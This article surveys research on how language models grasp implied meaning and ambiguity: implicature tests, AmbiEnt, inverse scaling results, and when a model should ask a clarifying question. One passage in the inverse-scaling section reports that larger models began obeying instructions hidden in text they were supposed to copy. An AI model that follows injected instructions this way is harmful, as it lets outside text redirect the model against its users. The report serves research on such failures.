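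The philosopher Paul Grice published the standard account of implied meaning in 1975. Listeners assume that a speaker is cooperating, which includes being truthful, relevant and clear and saying as much as the other person needs. The burglar's remark about gloves doesn't literally answer his partner's question about fingerprints, so the partner assumes it is relevant and looks for the connection. Gloves prevent fingerprints, and a cooperative speaker would have said if he had left some anyway, so the partner concludes that he left none. That conclusion isn't certain, because the burglar can add "but I took them off to open the safe" without contradicting himself, and his partner then has to drop it.

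In the early 2020s, researchers began to ask whether a model learns to understand implied meaning in pretraining or only in the tuning that follows. Studies from 2022 and 2025 reached different conclusions.

### Six hundred yes-or-no replies

Ruis, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding*, tested models on 600 short exchanges in which the reply implies yes or no. In one, Esther asks Juan whether he can come to her party on Friday, and Juan says that he has to work. A model got this item right if it gave the exchange a higher probability when it ended with "which means no" than when it ended with "which means yes". The researchers tried six wordings of every item. Guessing scores 50%, and people averaged 86.2%. The researchers kept items that looked ambiguous, unlike an earlier implicature test in BIG-Bench, and some of the human answers marked wrong turned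 out to reflect a second reading of the exchange.

The researchers grouped the models by how they had been trained after pretraining. Some had no further training, some had been tuned on conversations, and others had been tuned on collections of tasks with written instructions. They split this last group by whether the tuning used one instruction for a whole dataset or a new instruction for each example. The table gives some of the results, including those for GPT-4, which the team added in a 2023 revision.

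| Tuning after pretraining | Model | No examples in prompt | Five examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | GPT-3, 175 billion parameters | 57.7% | 68.7% |
| None | Cohere base model, 52 billion | 58.5% | 65.1% |
| Conversations | BlenderBot, 2.7 billion | 53.4% | 53.3% |
| One instruction per dataset | Flan-T5, 11 billion | 60.8% | 61.7% |
| New instruction per example | Cohere command, 52 billion | 60.2% | 75.4% |
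| New instruction per example | OpenAI text-davinci-001, size undisclosed | 72.3% | 74.5% |
| New instruction per example | GPT-4, size undisclosed | 81.8% | 82.0% |

Size mattered mostly for models that had the right kind of tuning. Without examples in the prompt, OpenAI's tuned 001 series rose from 56.5% for the smallest of its four models to 72.3% for the largest, and no other family improved significantly with size. With examples, some untuned families also improved, but slowly. GPT-3 gained 0.04 points per extra billion parameters between its two largest versions, compared with 0.15 for Cohere command. Ruis and colleagues extrapolated from these rates that GPT-3 would reach human-level accuracy at 642 billion parameters and Cohere command at 125 billion.

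A straight-line projection favors the case for scale, though. If accuracy instead rises by the same number of points with each tenfold increase in size, the same figures put GPT-3's crossing point at roughly a quadrillion parameters and Cohere command's at about 1.5 trillion.

Ruis and colleagues concluded that large-scale pretraining alone had not yet produced an understanding of implied meaning, though it might at a much larger scale, and that tuning on instructions written for each example was the important factor. A weakness of this conclusion is that OpenAI hadn't published how it trained its models, so nobody outside the company could say what else set them apart from the rest. Cohere's two models are better evidence because Cohere made the command model by tuning the base model. With five examples in the prompt, the command model scored ten points higher than the base model.

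Without examples, however, the two Cohere models were less than two points apart, and a single example took the command model from 60.2% to 72.8%. Examples with random answers worked just as well, so the model can't have been learning about implicature from them. It was presumably learning that it had to end with "yes" or "no", so a model that scores near 60% may still be able to do the task.

GPT-4's lead also came from the less interesting items. If someone answers "You know all these people?" with "Some", the reply implies "not all" in almost any setting. If someone turns down a nightcap with "I've gotta get up early", the listener has to know what late drinking does to early mornings. GPT-4 was well ahead of Cohere command on the first kind and about level with it on the second, where context does the work. (With written-out reasoning in the prompt it reached 86.5% overall, the human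 average.)

### Rubbish bags, jokes and irony

*A fine-grained comparison of pragmatic language understanding in humans and language models* (Hu, Floyd and colleagues, 2022) uses multiple-choice questions in which one of the wrong answers is the literal reading. A model's answers can therefore show whether it took a remark literally, which a yes-or-no score can't. In one question, Nate is about to leave the house when his wife points at a full bag of garbage and asks, "Are you going out?" The right answer is that she wants him to take the garbage with him, and the literal one is that she wants to know his plans. The questions cover seven phenomena, with 20 to 40 items each, and the study includes answers from 374 people for comparison.

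The largest models came close to people on some of the tasks. They did worst on jokes, irony, and replies that break Grice's rules on purpose, such as praising the coffee when a friend asks about last night's date. They did better on polite lies, indirect requests, metaphor, and judging whether two sentences belong together. Hu and colleagues list irony among the weak spots, though Yu and colleagues later described these results as nearly human on irony. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 picked the punchline people preferred only 55% of the time, but when it was wrong it tended to pick another funny ending rather than a dull one. On most of the other tasks, its mistakes were usually literal readings, as people's were.

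It is less clear how the models reached their right answers. The three best still did reasonably well on most tasks after the researchers shuffled the words in the stories, so they may have relied partly on single words that hinted at the answer.

Accuracy jumped once models passed a billion parameters, but Flan-T5 clearly beat another instruction-tuned model, Tk-Instruct, when both had three billion. The experiment can't separate the effect of size from that of tuning, because every model except the small GPT-2 had been through some form of instruction training. *PUB* (2024), a broader pragmatics benchmark, compared tuned models with their untuned versions. Tuning helped the small models, but the advantage shrank with size until large untuned models did about as well as the tuned ones. These results gave reason to doubt that models need tuning to understand implied meaning.

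### Two replies with the same content

Yu and colleagues returned to the problem in 2025 with models whose training history was public. Their dataset is based on the idea that a speaker's choice of words is informative because they could have chosen others. In one example, someone asks a colleague on a Friday evening, "Are you going to the gym?" The colleague could reply "Yes, I've been slacking off lately and need to catch up" or "Do I ever do anything else on a Friday?" Both mean yes, but the first is candid and the second is a joke between people who know each other. The model has to explain in a paragraph what the speaker means by one reply and why someone might choose it over the other.

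GPT-4o wrote the replies and reference explanations for 1,298 items, starting from scenarios in the two benchmarks just described. Three of the researchers, all with undergraduate training in pragmatics, checked each item and kept only the 650 that all three approved. Each of these appears twice in the final set of 1,300, with the order of the replies swapped so that every reply is the target once.

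The team tested six models at three stages (after pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation) and four untuned Qwen-3 models of different sizes, making 22 in total. GPT-4.1 scored each explanation out of ten against the reference. Base models with seven or eight billion parameters averaged around 6, and preference-tuned models generally scored 8 or more.

GPT-4.1 also compared explanations in pairs. The table shows how often the tuned version of a model beat its own base version.

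| Model | Supervised fine-tuning beats base | Preference tuning beats base |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, 7 billion | 73.1% | 89.2% |
| OLMo-2, 13 billion | 72.4% | about 90% |
| OLMo-2, 32 billion | 43.2% | 85.8% |
| Llama-3.1, 8 billion | 73.7% | 83.6% |
| Llama-3.1, 70 billion | 61.3% | 89.0% |

Each training stage improved on the last, except that the base version of the 32-billion-parameter OLMo-2 beat the fine-tuned version by 56.7% to 43.2%. In both families, supervised fine-tuning helped the largest model least, which agrees with *PUB*. By contrast, preference-tuned versions won more than four times in five at every size, and at 32 billion parameters the preference-tuned version beat the fine-tuned one 92.3% of the time.

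The cleanest comparison for the effect of size is between the two Llama models, which had the same training text. The 70-billion-parameter model won 66% to 34%, but the small Llama's preference-tuned version beat its own base version by more, 83.6% to 16.4%. By this measure, ordinary post-training did more for the small model's explanations than having nearly nine times the parameters would, though a win rate only counts how often one answer is better, not by how much. The post-training used general instruction and preference data, so this is good evidence for the tuning claim. *Understand the Implication* (2025) describes training models on implicature itself, with written reasoning, and the gains carried over to figurative language and other related tasks. Those gains come from data designed for interpretation, so they aren't evidence about scale alone.

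More training text also seemed to help. The Qwen-3 base model with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on 36 trillion tokens, averaged 6.48, while the OLMo-2 model with 7 billion parameters, trained on 4 trillion tokens, averaged 6.13. Yu and colleagues present this as small models catching up through data, but training computation is roughly proportional to parameters multiplied by tokens, and by this estimate the Qwen model used more than twice as much. The two corpora also differ in content, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of quantity.

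### Why the studies disagree about untuned models

Ruis and colleagues found that untuned models performed close to chance, while Yu and colleagues found them fairly competent. The two findings disagree less than they seem to, because the scores are hard to compare. Guessing on a yes-or-no test would score about 50%, but nobody knows what a model with no grasp of implicature would score out of ten for a fluent paragraph. The 2025 study also has no human score to compare with the score of 6.

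Prompting accounts for some of the rest. Untuned models don't reliably answer questions, so Yu and colleagues gave every model a standard preamble with sample answers by a helpful assistant, but no worked examples of the task. Ruis's base models had no such help in the zero-example condition, and the Cohere result suggests that it can raise scores a lot. *Larry Caused the Car to Stop, But the Model Didn't Notice* (2026) gives an extreme case. A speaker who says "caused the car to stop" instead of "stopped the car" implies that Larry did it in some unusual way. On 188 items of this kind, Google's small Gemini Flash-Lite scored 0% when asked directly (it answered "neutral" every time), 21.8% with step-by-step reasoning, and 100% with a prompt about the principle itself. The score depended so heavily on the prompt that none of these figures alone measures the model's ability.

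The models had also changed, and this turned out to matter most. Yu and colleagues ran Ruis's original yes-or-no test, without examples, on newer base models. OLMo-2 scored 71.7% with 7 billion parameters, 70.5% with 13 billion and 75.5% with 32 billion. The Qwen-3 models' scores rose from 63.8% with 0.6 billion to 69.5% with 4 billion. GPT-3, with 175 billion, had scored 57.7%. The best of the new base models also scored higher than text-davinci-001, the tuned model whose result had seemed to show that tuning was necessary. The 2022 finding was correct for the models of that year, but it doesn't hold for pretraining in general.

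Training compute doesn't explain the improvement. GPT-3, which OpenAI trained on about 300 billion tokens, used nearly twice as much compute as the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 but scored 14 points lower. OLMo-2 was trained on about 13 times as much text, which is also a form of scale, and that text may have been better. Its score may also overstate its ability, because the test items come from a collection published in 2020 and could have ended up in the newer training data. Text gathered after 2022 may also include conversations with chatbots, in which case pretraining on it would partly act as tuning.

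The third difference is a strength of the newer study, whose researchers knew what each training stage had added. Ruis and colleagues had to infer this from what the successful models had in common. But all the newer study's tuned versions came from one organisation, the Allen Institute for AI, and another developer's tuning might have different effects.

### How much a six is worth

GPT-4o wrote the reference answers and GPT-4.1 marked the explanations. Both are OpenAI models, so a high score could mean that a model explains jokes the way OpenAI's models do. To check this, two trained annotators rated 150 single explanations and 150 pairs. On single explanations, the human and machine rankings correlated at about 0.85 for the base and fine-tuned models and 0.65 for the preference-tuned ones. On pairs, agreement corrected for chance was 0.56 for base against fine-tuned models and about 0.7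 for the other comparisons. These results make it unlikely that the choice of judge explains the broad ordering of the stages, but they leave more doubt about small differences such as 56.7% to 43.2%.

The average for base models is probably too high, because it excludes answers that GPT-4.1 marked "Invalid" for incoherence, and base models produce more of these. The marking was also lenient. In one printed example, Callie arrives two hours late for dinner, Jason says how glad he is that she could fit them into her busy schedule, and she jokes about being fashionably late. The answer from OLMo-2's 7-billion base model described Jason's sarcasm as appreciation and Callie's reply as gratitude. It still got 5 out of 10 for noting the light tone, so an average of 6 could include many misreadings.

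Preference-tuned models may also score well because their answers are likeable, whether or not they understood the speaker better. In a printed example about a nervous skydiver, the winning preference-tuned answer gives much the same intention (reassurance) as the losing one, but it is longer and compares the two replies. The task asked for that comparison, so the win is fair. A preference for fuller answers couldn't have affected the score on the yes-or-no test, however.

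Like the Winograd schemas, the dataset allows only one right reading per item. "Do I ever do anything else on a Friday?" could be friendly, a little boastful, or irritated at a question the colleague asks every week, but a model that gave all three readings might lose marks.

### Newer models, 2026

The leading models of autumn 2026 seem to have no published implicature scores. *PILAPS* (2026), one of the newest benchmarks, covers Gemini-3.5-Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the lighter models in their ranges. The most recent large model with usable results is GPT-5.4, from March.

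In *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models*, Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues (2026) gave models an utterance and a proposed interpretation and asked whether the interpretation was true. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5.4 accepted 81% of the implicatures in dialogues written for research, compared with 91% for people. It accepted 44% of 50 implicatures taken from real telephone conversations, compared with 78% for people.

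That second gap is hard to interpret because the right answer in this part of the experiment is always "true", so the score partly measures how readily a model says "true". The smallest Qwen 3 model scored exactly zero on every type of item, far below guessing. Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters accepted 70% of the telephone implicatures, and 92% when the researchers removed the conversation. People had an easier standard to meet than declaring an item true. They rated likelihood on a seven-point scale, and an item counted as recognised if its average rating was above the raters' usual level. One of the telephone implicatures, drawn from "We're close to the golf course", is that the speakers play golf near their home, and a cautious reader could reasonably call that unproven. Having only "true" as the right answer also makes the size trends in this study, upwards for Qwen 2.5 and downwards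 for Gemma 3, weak evidence about scale.

*DRInQ* (Arai and Ren, 2026) avoids this by offering five interpretations of a question, only one of which fits the situation. On 400 hard items, the three sizes of GPT-5 scored 45%, 56% and 62% from smallest to largest. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored highest of the models, at 67%, and people averaged 88%. This is decent evidence that size still helps, but the gap between models and people is partly a result of how the items were selected. The researchers kept only items on which at least four of five annotators agreed, and chose the hard ones partly because models and annotators disagreed about them. On the full set, GPT-4o scored 82%. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026) reports that models from three companies, given vague building instructions, filled the gaps as a cooperative listener would in 89% to 98% of cases.

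Models that missed a hint in 2022 usually took it literally, but the models in *DRInQ* often read too much into a remark. In Arai and Ren's example, an older sibling sees a younger one struggling with heavy groceries and asks, confidently, "Do you need me to carry some of your shopping?" People take this as an offer of help. The models chose "You clearly can't handle that by yourself", apparently because of the word "confidently". Prompts that told models to read charitably, or not to go beyond the evidence, helped the smaller GPT models but made little or no difference to the larger ones.

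## 2023 to 2025: seeing that a sentence has more than one reading

A model can get a perfect score on a Winograd schema test by always choosing the most likely reading, so measuring whether it notices when the context leaves more than one reading open requires a separate test.

*Correct-Detect* (Shore, Scheinberg and colleagues, 2025) measured both disambiguation, which is all a Winograd exam tests, and the recognition of ambiguity, using similar sentences for each. In "Matthew emailed Joshua because he wanted to ask a question", "he" is almost certainly Matthew. In "The sister-in-law texted Amanda because she is moving abroad soon", either woman could be moving. The dataset has 962 clear sentences like the first and 968 ambiguous ones like the second. When the researchers asked only who the pronoun referred to, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters named the expected person in 90.3%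 of the clear sentences but flagged the ambiguity in only 3.7% of the ambiguous ones.

### The cat and the car

The best-known test of recognising ambiguity comes from *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2023). They wanted to detect different readings without first defining what a reading is, so they used natural language inference, a standard exercise that pairs a premise with a hypothesis. The label is "entailment" if the premise makes the hypothesis true, "contradiction" if the premise makes it false, and "neutral" if the premise leaves the matter open. If a sentence has two readings that matter, the label depends on which one the reader takes.

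One premise is "I'm afraid the cat was hit by a car", and the hypothesis is that the cat was not hit. If "I'm afraid" means "I'm worried", the speaker doesn't know what happened and the label is neutral. If it means "I'm sorry to tell you", the cat was hit and the label is contradiction. The item has both labels, each with a rewritten premise that allows only one reading. When nine crowdworkers had to give the original sentence a single label, seven chose neutral and two chose contradiction. In a conventional dataset, the label would probably have been "neutral" and the other two answers would have counted as errors. All nine agreed on the label for each rewritten premise.

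The same thing happened across the ambiguous items, where agreement between annotators rose from 0.12 on the originals to 0.67 on the rewrites, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Much of the apparent disagreement came from ambiguity in the sentences.

The dataset, AmbiEnt (for "ambiguity in entailment"), has 1,645 items, about 35% of which are ambiguous. Liu and colleagues wrote or collected 142 of the items. For the rest, an OpenAI model generated sentence pairs modelled on pairs that annotators had disagreed on. Linguistics students then labelled the new pairs, and the researchers checked the labels.

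In the main test, the prompt identified the item as ambiguous and included four worked examples. Each model had to write out the readings and label each one. Crowdworkers judged GPT-4's answers correct on 32% of a 50-item sample. They accepted the dataset's own rewrites 89.7% of the time. With only 50 items, the 32% could be off by about 13 points in either direction, far less than the 58-point gap between the two figures.

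| Model | Written readings judged correct | True-or-false questions (chance 50%) | Continuation test (chance 32.8%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 | 0% | 56.4% | 81.0% |
| LLaMA, 65 billion | 10% | 55.0% | 68.9% |
| GPT-3 | 2% | 57.8% | 75.7% |
| InstructGPT | 4% | 49.6% | 71.4% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 18% | 57.7% | not tested |
| GPT-4 | 32% | 63.0% | not tested |

The true-or-false questions were about whether a sentence may, must or cannot have a given meaning. GPT-4's answers often contradicted each other. For 76% of the pairs of readings, it answered "true" to the claims that the sentence may mean either one, that it can only mean the first, and that it can only mean the second.

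### Readings that a model has but doesn't report

The continuation test looks for the readings in a model's probabilities instead of its answers. Liu and colleagues had each model write 100 continuations of every unambiguous rewrite, d. They then checked how much less likely the model found each continuation, c, after the original ambiguous sentence, a. The average of

log P(c | d) − log P(c | a)

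estimates the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. It stays small if a model that has read only "I'm afraid the cat was hit by a car" is prepared both for a phone call to find out and for a burial in the garden. Suppose the model's expectations are a mixture of the two readings and it gives one of them a share q. The divergence for that reading then can't exceed ln(1/q), which is 0.7 for an even split and 4.6 for a share of one in a hundred.

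The researchers made a distractor by swapping one noun in the sentence, such as "library" for "school". A model passed an item if every true reading had a smaller divergence than the distractor. Flan-T5 passed 81% of the time, although the crowdworkers had rejected everything it wrote in the main test. GPT-3 passed 76% of the time, after scoring 2% in the main test. So a model's predictions can allow for a reading that the model can't describe. The test is lenient, though, because a model could pass while treating the rarer reading as very unlikely, which wouldn't help the assistant guess what her manager meant about the door.

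Liu and colleagues thought that more scale and more training on human feedback might bring further gains, but they expected the trend to be unclear. They hypothesised that larger models may overfit to common interpretations and get worse at recognising rare ones. They pointed out that GPT-4 did best on two of the tests, while Flan-T5, the smallest model, did best on the third. This is weak support, because GPT-4 wasn't run on the third test, which needs probabilities that OpenAI's interface didn't supply. On the written test, the newest model did best, contrary to the hypothesis.

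### Newer models

There seems to be no public AmbiEnt score for a 2026 model. Shore and colleagues tested GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 on 62 pairs of AmbiEnt items, using prompts that allowed "ambiguous" as an answer. With one prompt, neither model recognized any of the ambiguous items as ambiguous. With another, GPT-4o recognized 21% and Llama 3.1 recognized 1.6%. These figures aren't comparable with GPT-4's 32%, because Liu's prompt already stated that the items were ambiguous.

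On the pronoun sentences, GPT-4o reported ambiguity much more readily, but too often. When the prompt invited it to answer "Ambiguous", it did so for 83.4% of the open sentences, up from 22.9% without the invitation, but its accuracy on the clear sentences fell from 87.7% to 41.9%. When the prompt's instruction began with "Wait", GPT-4o called nearly everything ambiguous, scoring 99.6% on the open sentences and 5.2% on the clear ones. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 showed the same trade-off.

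GPT-4o can still partly tell ambiguous sentences from clear ones. It got 41.9% of the clear ones right, when it could have got at most 16.6% by saying "ambiguous" to 83.4% of all sentences regardless of content. But it is bad at deciding how much doubt is worth mentioning. Shore and colleagues suspect that training and testing cause this, since right-or-wrong marking rewards a confident guess and gives no credit for an honest "unclear". They predict quick progress once the incentives change.

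People scored 78.5% on the open sentences and 76.8% on the clear ones, which looks far better than any model's scores. But they answered on a five-point scale, and "probably Matthew" counted as correct for a clear sentence and as noticing the ambiguity for an open one. Someone who said "probably" every time could have scored 100% on both. If only "definitely" counts as correct, human accuracy on the clear sentences drops to 50.9%, not very far above GPT-4o's 41.9%. It is better to compare people with the models when both used the five-point scale. People's answers moved sharply towards the uncertain middle when the sentences were open, while GPT-4o's moved slightly and Llama's didn't adjust.

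Newer and larger models don't reliably do better. *Evaluating Chinese Ambiguity Understanding in Large Language Models* (2026) found that Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters identified ambiguous Chinese sentences better than any other model tested, including models from the later Qwen3 series. The measure was macro-F1, which gives ambiguous and unambiguous sentences equal weight, so a model can't score well by labeling every sentence unambiguous.

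The most recent large model with a relevant score is again GPT-5.4. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) tested it on Ambrosia, a benchmark that involves turning ambiguous questions into database queries, in a comparison that must have been added after the paper's first version. GPT-5.4, with its reasoning effort set to high, covered every reading of a question in 16.0% of cases, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 14.5%.

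### When bigger models do worse

The worry that larger models stick to common readings is about inverse scaling. The Inverse Scaling Prize was a public contest, with $250,000 on offer, to find examples. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the eleven winners out of 99 submissions. Most of the models in the contest had only been pretrained, so the results bear mainly on the pretraining claim.

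One winner, NeQA, adds "not" to 300 ordinary quiz questions. One example is "A beagle is not a type of what, a dog or a pigeon?" Small models got about half right, no better than guessing. In many model series, accuracy fell below chance once training passed roughly 10^22 operations, because the larger models gave answers that would be correct without the "not", such as "dog" for the beagle question.

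A little arithmetic shows how knowledge can hurt. Let k be the probability that the model knows the ordinary fact, and m the probability that it takes the "not" into account when it does. If it guesses whenever it doesn't know the fact, its accuracy is

(1 − k)/2 + k·m

A model that knows nothing scores 50%. One with k = 0.8 and m = 0.2 scores 26%, and raising k to 0.95 brings that down to 21.5%. More knowledge lowers the score whenever m is below one half. With k still at 0.95, raising m to 0.9 increases the score to 88%. McKenzie and colleagues call this kind of trap a distractor task, meaning an easier task that resembles the real one and that models learn to do first.

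Two other winners test whether a model can override something familiar. In Memo Trap, the model must complete "Absence makes the heart grow" so that the quote ends in "heavy" rather than the usual "fonder". Even GPT-4 scored below chance on this task, and below every GPT-3 model. In Redefine, the model is told to treat π as 462 and must give its first digit. McKenzie and colleagues attribute these failures to a strong prior, meaning that larger models rely more on what they learned in pretraining and less on the prompt. This is closer to what Liu and colleagues feared about common readings.

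### What the curves can forecast

Google researchers then ran the same eleven tasks on PaLM, whose largest version had about five times the training compute of any model in the contest. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) reported that, as model size increased, performance fell and then recovered on six tasks, kept falling on four, and improved throughout on one. The table shows PaLM's accuracy on the tasks just described, where guessing would score 50%. The prompts for the last two columns included one solved example, with written reasoning only in the final column.

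| Task | 1 billion | 8 billion | 62 billion | 540 billion | 540 billion, one example | 540 billion, example with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeQA | 43.7% | 46.3% | 29.0% | 40.0% | 61.7% | 89.0% |
| Memo Trap | 54.6% | 33.5% | 31.0% | 40.2% | 65.9% | 82.5% |
| Redefine | 71.5% | 64.7% | 56.7% | 44.1% | 65.3% | 71.4% |

Wei and colleagues count NeQA and Memo Trap among the recoveries, though they acknowledge that on both tasks the largest model still did worse than the smallest one and worse than chance. The results in the last two columns are more encouraging, but they relied on more than scale. Somebody had to write an example for each task, and the reasoning in it showed the model how to avoid that task's trap.

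A falling curve therefore supports a forecast only for somewhat larger models of the same kind, given the same prompt. Five times the compute reversed the trend on more than half of the tasks. A U-shaped curve shows that the decline wasn't permanent, but not how far the recovery will go. On NeQA and Memo Trap, only one model shows the recovery. Rising curves can also reverse. On a task called Prompt Injection, models first got better at following the original instruction, then got worse at larger sizes because they started obeying instructions hidden in the text they were supposed to copy.

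McKenzie and colleagues think the cause of a decline is a better guide to how a larger model will perform than the shape of the decline. They expect a distractor task to stop being a problem once a model can do the harder task. They make no such prediction for strong priors, because a larger model might learn when to trust the prompt or might stick even more closely to its training data. None of the eleven tasks requires a model to keep two readings open, so applying their curves to ambiguity is only an analogy.

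Inverse scaling may also persist in newer models on a minority of questions. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) reports that larger models did worse on 115 benchmark problems, which made up between 3.9% and 11.3% of each benchmark. The models tested included Llama models of up to 405 billion parameters. But when researchers pick problems because large models failed them, some will be included by chance, and the average effect will look bigger than it is.

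### How post-training can narrow the answers

Post-training doesn't always weaken a strong prior. In another of the contest's tasks, models had to copy a sentence exactly, including a mistake such as "prios" for "priors". Larger models tended to correct the mistake, and the trend was stronger in two series of models that had been tuned on human ratings.

Preference training can also narrow a model's answers more directly. Training that uses a reward model, a separate model that scores answers, usually adds a penalty for moving away from the earlier probabilities. The ideal solution multiplies each answer's earlier probability by e^(r/β), where r is the score and β is the strength of the penalty, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a model starts with odds of two to one that the manager's message is about the job offer rather than the office door. If both readings get the same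 score, the odds stay at two to one. If the job offer scores one point higher and β is 0.25, the odds become about 109 to 1, and the office door almost disappears from the answers. A small difference in score is enough to do this, even if people would have been equally happy with either answer.

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) present some evidence in *Artificial Hivemind* that reward models do make such distinctions. They collected 31,250 human judgements of answers to open-ended requests, with 25 people judging each item. Reward models' scores agreed less with people's average ratings when the answers were of similar quality or when the raters disagreed. Some of that drop was inevitable, because much of the difference between nearly equal ratings is noise. Even so, training on these scores could teach a model to favour one of several answers that people like equally.

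The better-known part of the study measured how similar the models' answers are. Jiang and colleagues had 25 models answer each of 100 open-ended requests 50 times. They converted the answers into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's content, and compared them on a scale where 1 means identical. Answers from the same model had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Averages between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, while answers to unrelated requests scored 0.1 to 0.2. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river.

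Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, objected that answers to unrelated requests set too low a baseline for similarity. They instead compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, and found a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8, compared with 61% in one of Jiang's experiments. Some of the original effect remains after this correction, but much of it came from the answers being about the same topic.

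It is also unclear whether models are narrower than people, who have themselves compared time to a river since antiquity. Jiang and colleagues didn't collect human answers. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some in a small pilot, but left it out of their comparison because they suspected that most of the submissions came from language models.

The similarity can't be attributed to post-training alone either. Jiang and colleagues cite earlier studies that attribute lost diversity to alignment training, synthetic data and too little variety in the training text. They acknowledge that their own experiment doesn't separate these causes.

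### Getting the spread back

If the other readings survive in a model's probabilities, as the continuation test suggests, it may be possible to bring them out without retraining. Jiang and colleagues tried min-p sampling, which lets a model choose less likely words when it is less confident. It reduced the most extreme repetition, but 81% of pairs still had a similarity above 0.7. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that human ratings collected by min-p's own developers don't show it increasing diversity, so its failure is weak evidence about other methods.

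They instead tested rewording the prompt, with 15 models and 12 topics. The strongest version told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. This raised the effective rank of a model's answers, roughly the number of independent directions in which their embeddings vary, from 17.4 to 28.9. The effective number of ideas, which is e raised to the entropy of their shares, rose from 3.34 to 3.99, but that change could easily be chance. By this measure, two equally common ideas count as 2, and a two-to-one split counts as 1.89. The most common idea's share of answers fell, but the share that the labelling model couldn't classify roughly doubled.

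The extra variety may be useless for interpretation. A poet's prompt might well produce a startling explanation of why the fisherman's wife wants the door open, with nothing in the story to support it.

Training a model to recognise several readings has produced larger gains. Liu and colleagues trained RoBERTa on data in which annotators had sometimes disagreed, and had it predict a set of labels instead of one. It got the exact set right for 43.6% of AmbiEnt items, compared with 14.3% for guessing. They also used a similar model to screen political claims for ambiguity. One claim was that Rhode Island is "almost dead last" in how long murderers must serve before parole, which could mean almost the longest time or almost the shortest. The model flagged 88.8% of the claims that fact-checkers had described as ambiguous. Those made up only 12.4% of all the claims it flagged, though some of the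 others were ambiguous too.

The largest gain is on Ambrosia, where GPT-5.4 covered all the readings in 16.0% of cases. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* reports 74.1% for IntentRL, a method that trains a model to answer under several readings at once instead of picking one or asking the user. The training didn't hurt the general performance of the base model, Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters. The small model was trained for this task and GPT-5.4 was only prompted, so the result shows that a few billion parameters are enough for the task with training, not that the small model understands language better. Researchers can check answers on Ambrosia automatically, because each reading of a question corresponds to a database query they can run. The manager's message has no such query, so someone would have to ask her which reading she meant.

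## 2024 to 2026: teaching models to ask when an instruction is unclear

An assistant who sees two readings of a manager's instruction to "Leave the door open for him" has to decide whether to act on the likelier one or take a little of the manager's time to ask. Tests of ambiguous sentences in isolation measure whether a model sees the second reading, but not how it chooses between acting and asking.

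### When a question pays

Suppose the two readings have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, a right result is worth 1 and a wrong one is worth 0. Acting on the likelier reading is then worth 0.7 on average. Asking leads to the right result, so it is worth 1 minus the cost of the question, and it is the better choice if that cost is below 0.3. Now suppose a wrong result does harm and costs 2, perhaps because an agent deletes the wrong files. Guessing is worth only 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1, and asking pays at any cost up to 0.9. If p is the probability of the likelier reading and L is the harm from a wrong result, asking pays whenever it costs less than

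(1 − p)(1 + L)

Only p, the probability a model gives the likelier reading, depends on interpretation. A model that sets p at 0.95 when it should be 0.7 will value a question at 0.05 instead of 0.3, so it will guess too often even if it judges the stakes correctly. But a model can get p right and still ask too seldom because its training taught it to undervalue questions.

The formula assumes that the reply resolves the ambiguity. If that happens only one time in four, and the model otherwise guesses as before, the question is worth a quarter as much, or 0.075 instead of 0.3 in the first example. Sometimes the model has a better option than guessing or asking. The assistant could both open the door and be friendly, and a programming agent can often find the missing detail in the code.

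### Why marking one reply at a time teaches guessing

If a developer trains a model by scoring single replies, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, a clarifying question always scores 0. A guess that is right 70% of the time scores 0.7 on average, and even a guess among ten equally likely readings scores 0.1. Training favours whatever scores highest, so a model of any size learns to guess. A larger model might be able to list the possible readings perfectly, but it would still score higher by picking one.

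Penalizing wrong answers only partly fixes this. Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores −2, and a question scores 0. A guess with a 0.7 chance of being right then scores 0.1 on average, so the model still does better to guess than to ask. When the chance is below two thirds, a guess averages less than 0 and the model does better not to guess. But an empty reply scores the same as a good question, so the training doesn't teach the model what to ask.

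Real preference training is less crude, since the annotators who compare replies can give a question some credit. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that annotators give questions too little credit. They usually rank candidates for the next reply without seeing how the conversation would continue after a question, so a complete answer built on an unfounded assumption can look better than a question.

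That is speculation, as they say themselves, but Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, give an example of it with an automatic judge. A user wants a Python function that splits a text file into tokens. One reply supplies code that also converts the text to lower case and removes common words, which nobody requested. The other reply asks about the user's preferences first. The judge, which scored each reply for helpfulness, rated the unrequested code higher, although it was wrong. A score based only on correct code gave both replies zero. (This is a single example, and the researchers chose it.)

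### The cost of guessing early

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) tested what happens when a user supplies missing information later. They split each of 600 instructions into pieces, covering six kinds of task, including programming, database queries, school maths and summaries. One maths problem became the opening message "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?", followed by separate messages about how many snowballs Jay needs, how fast he makes them and how fast they melt. GPT-4o-mini played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn.

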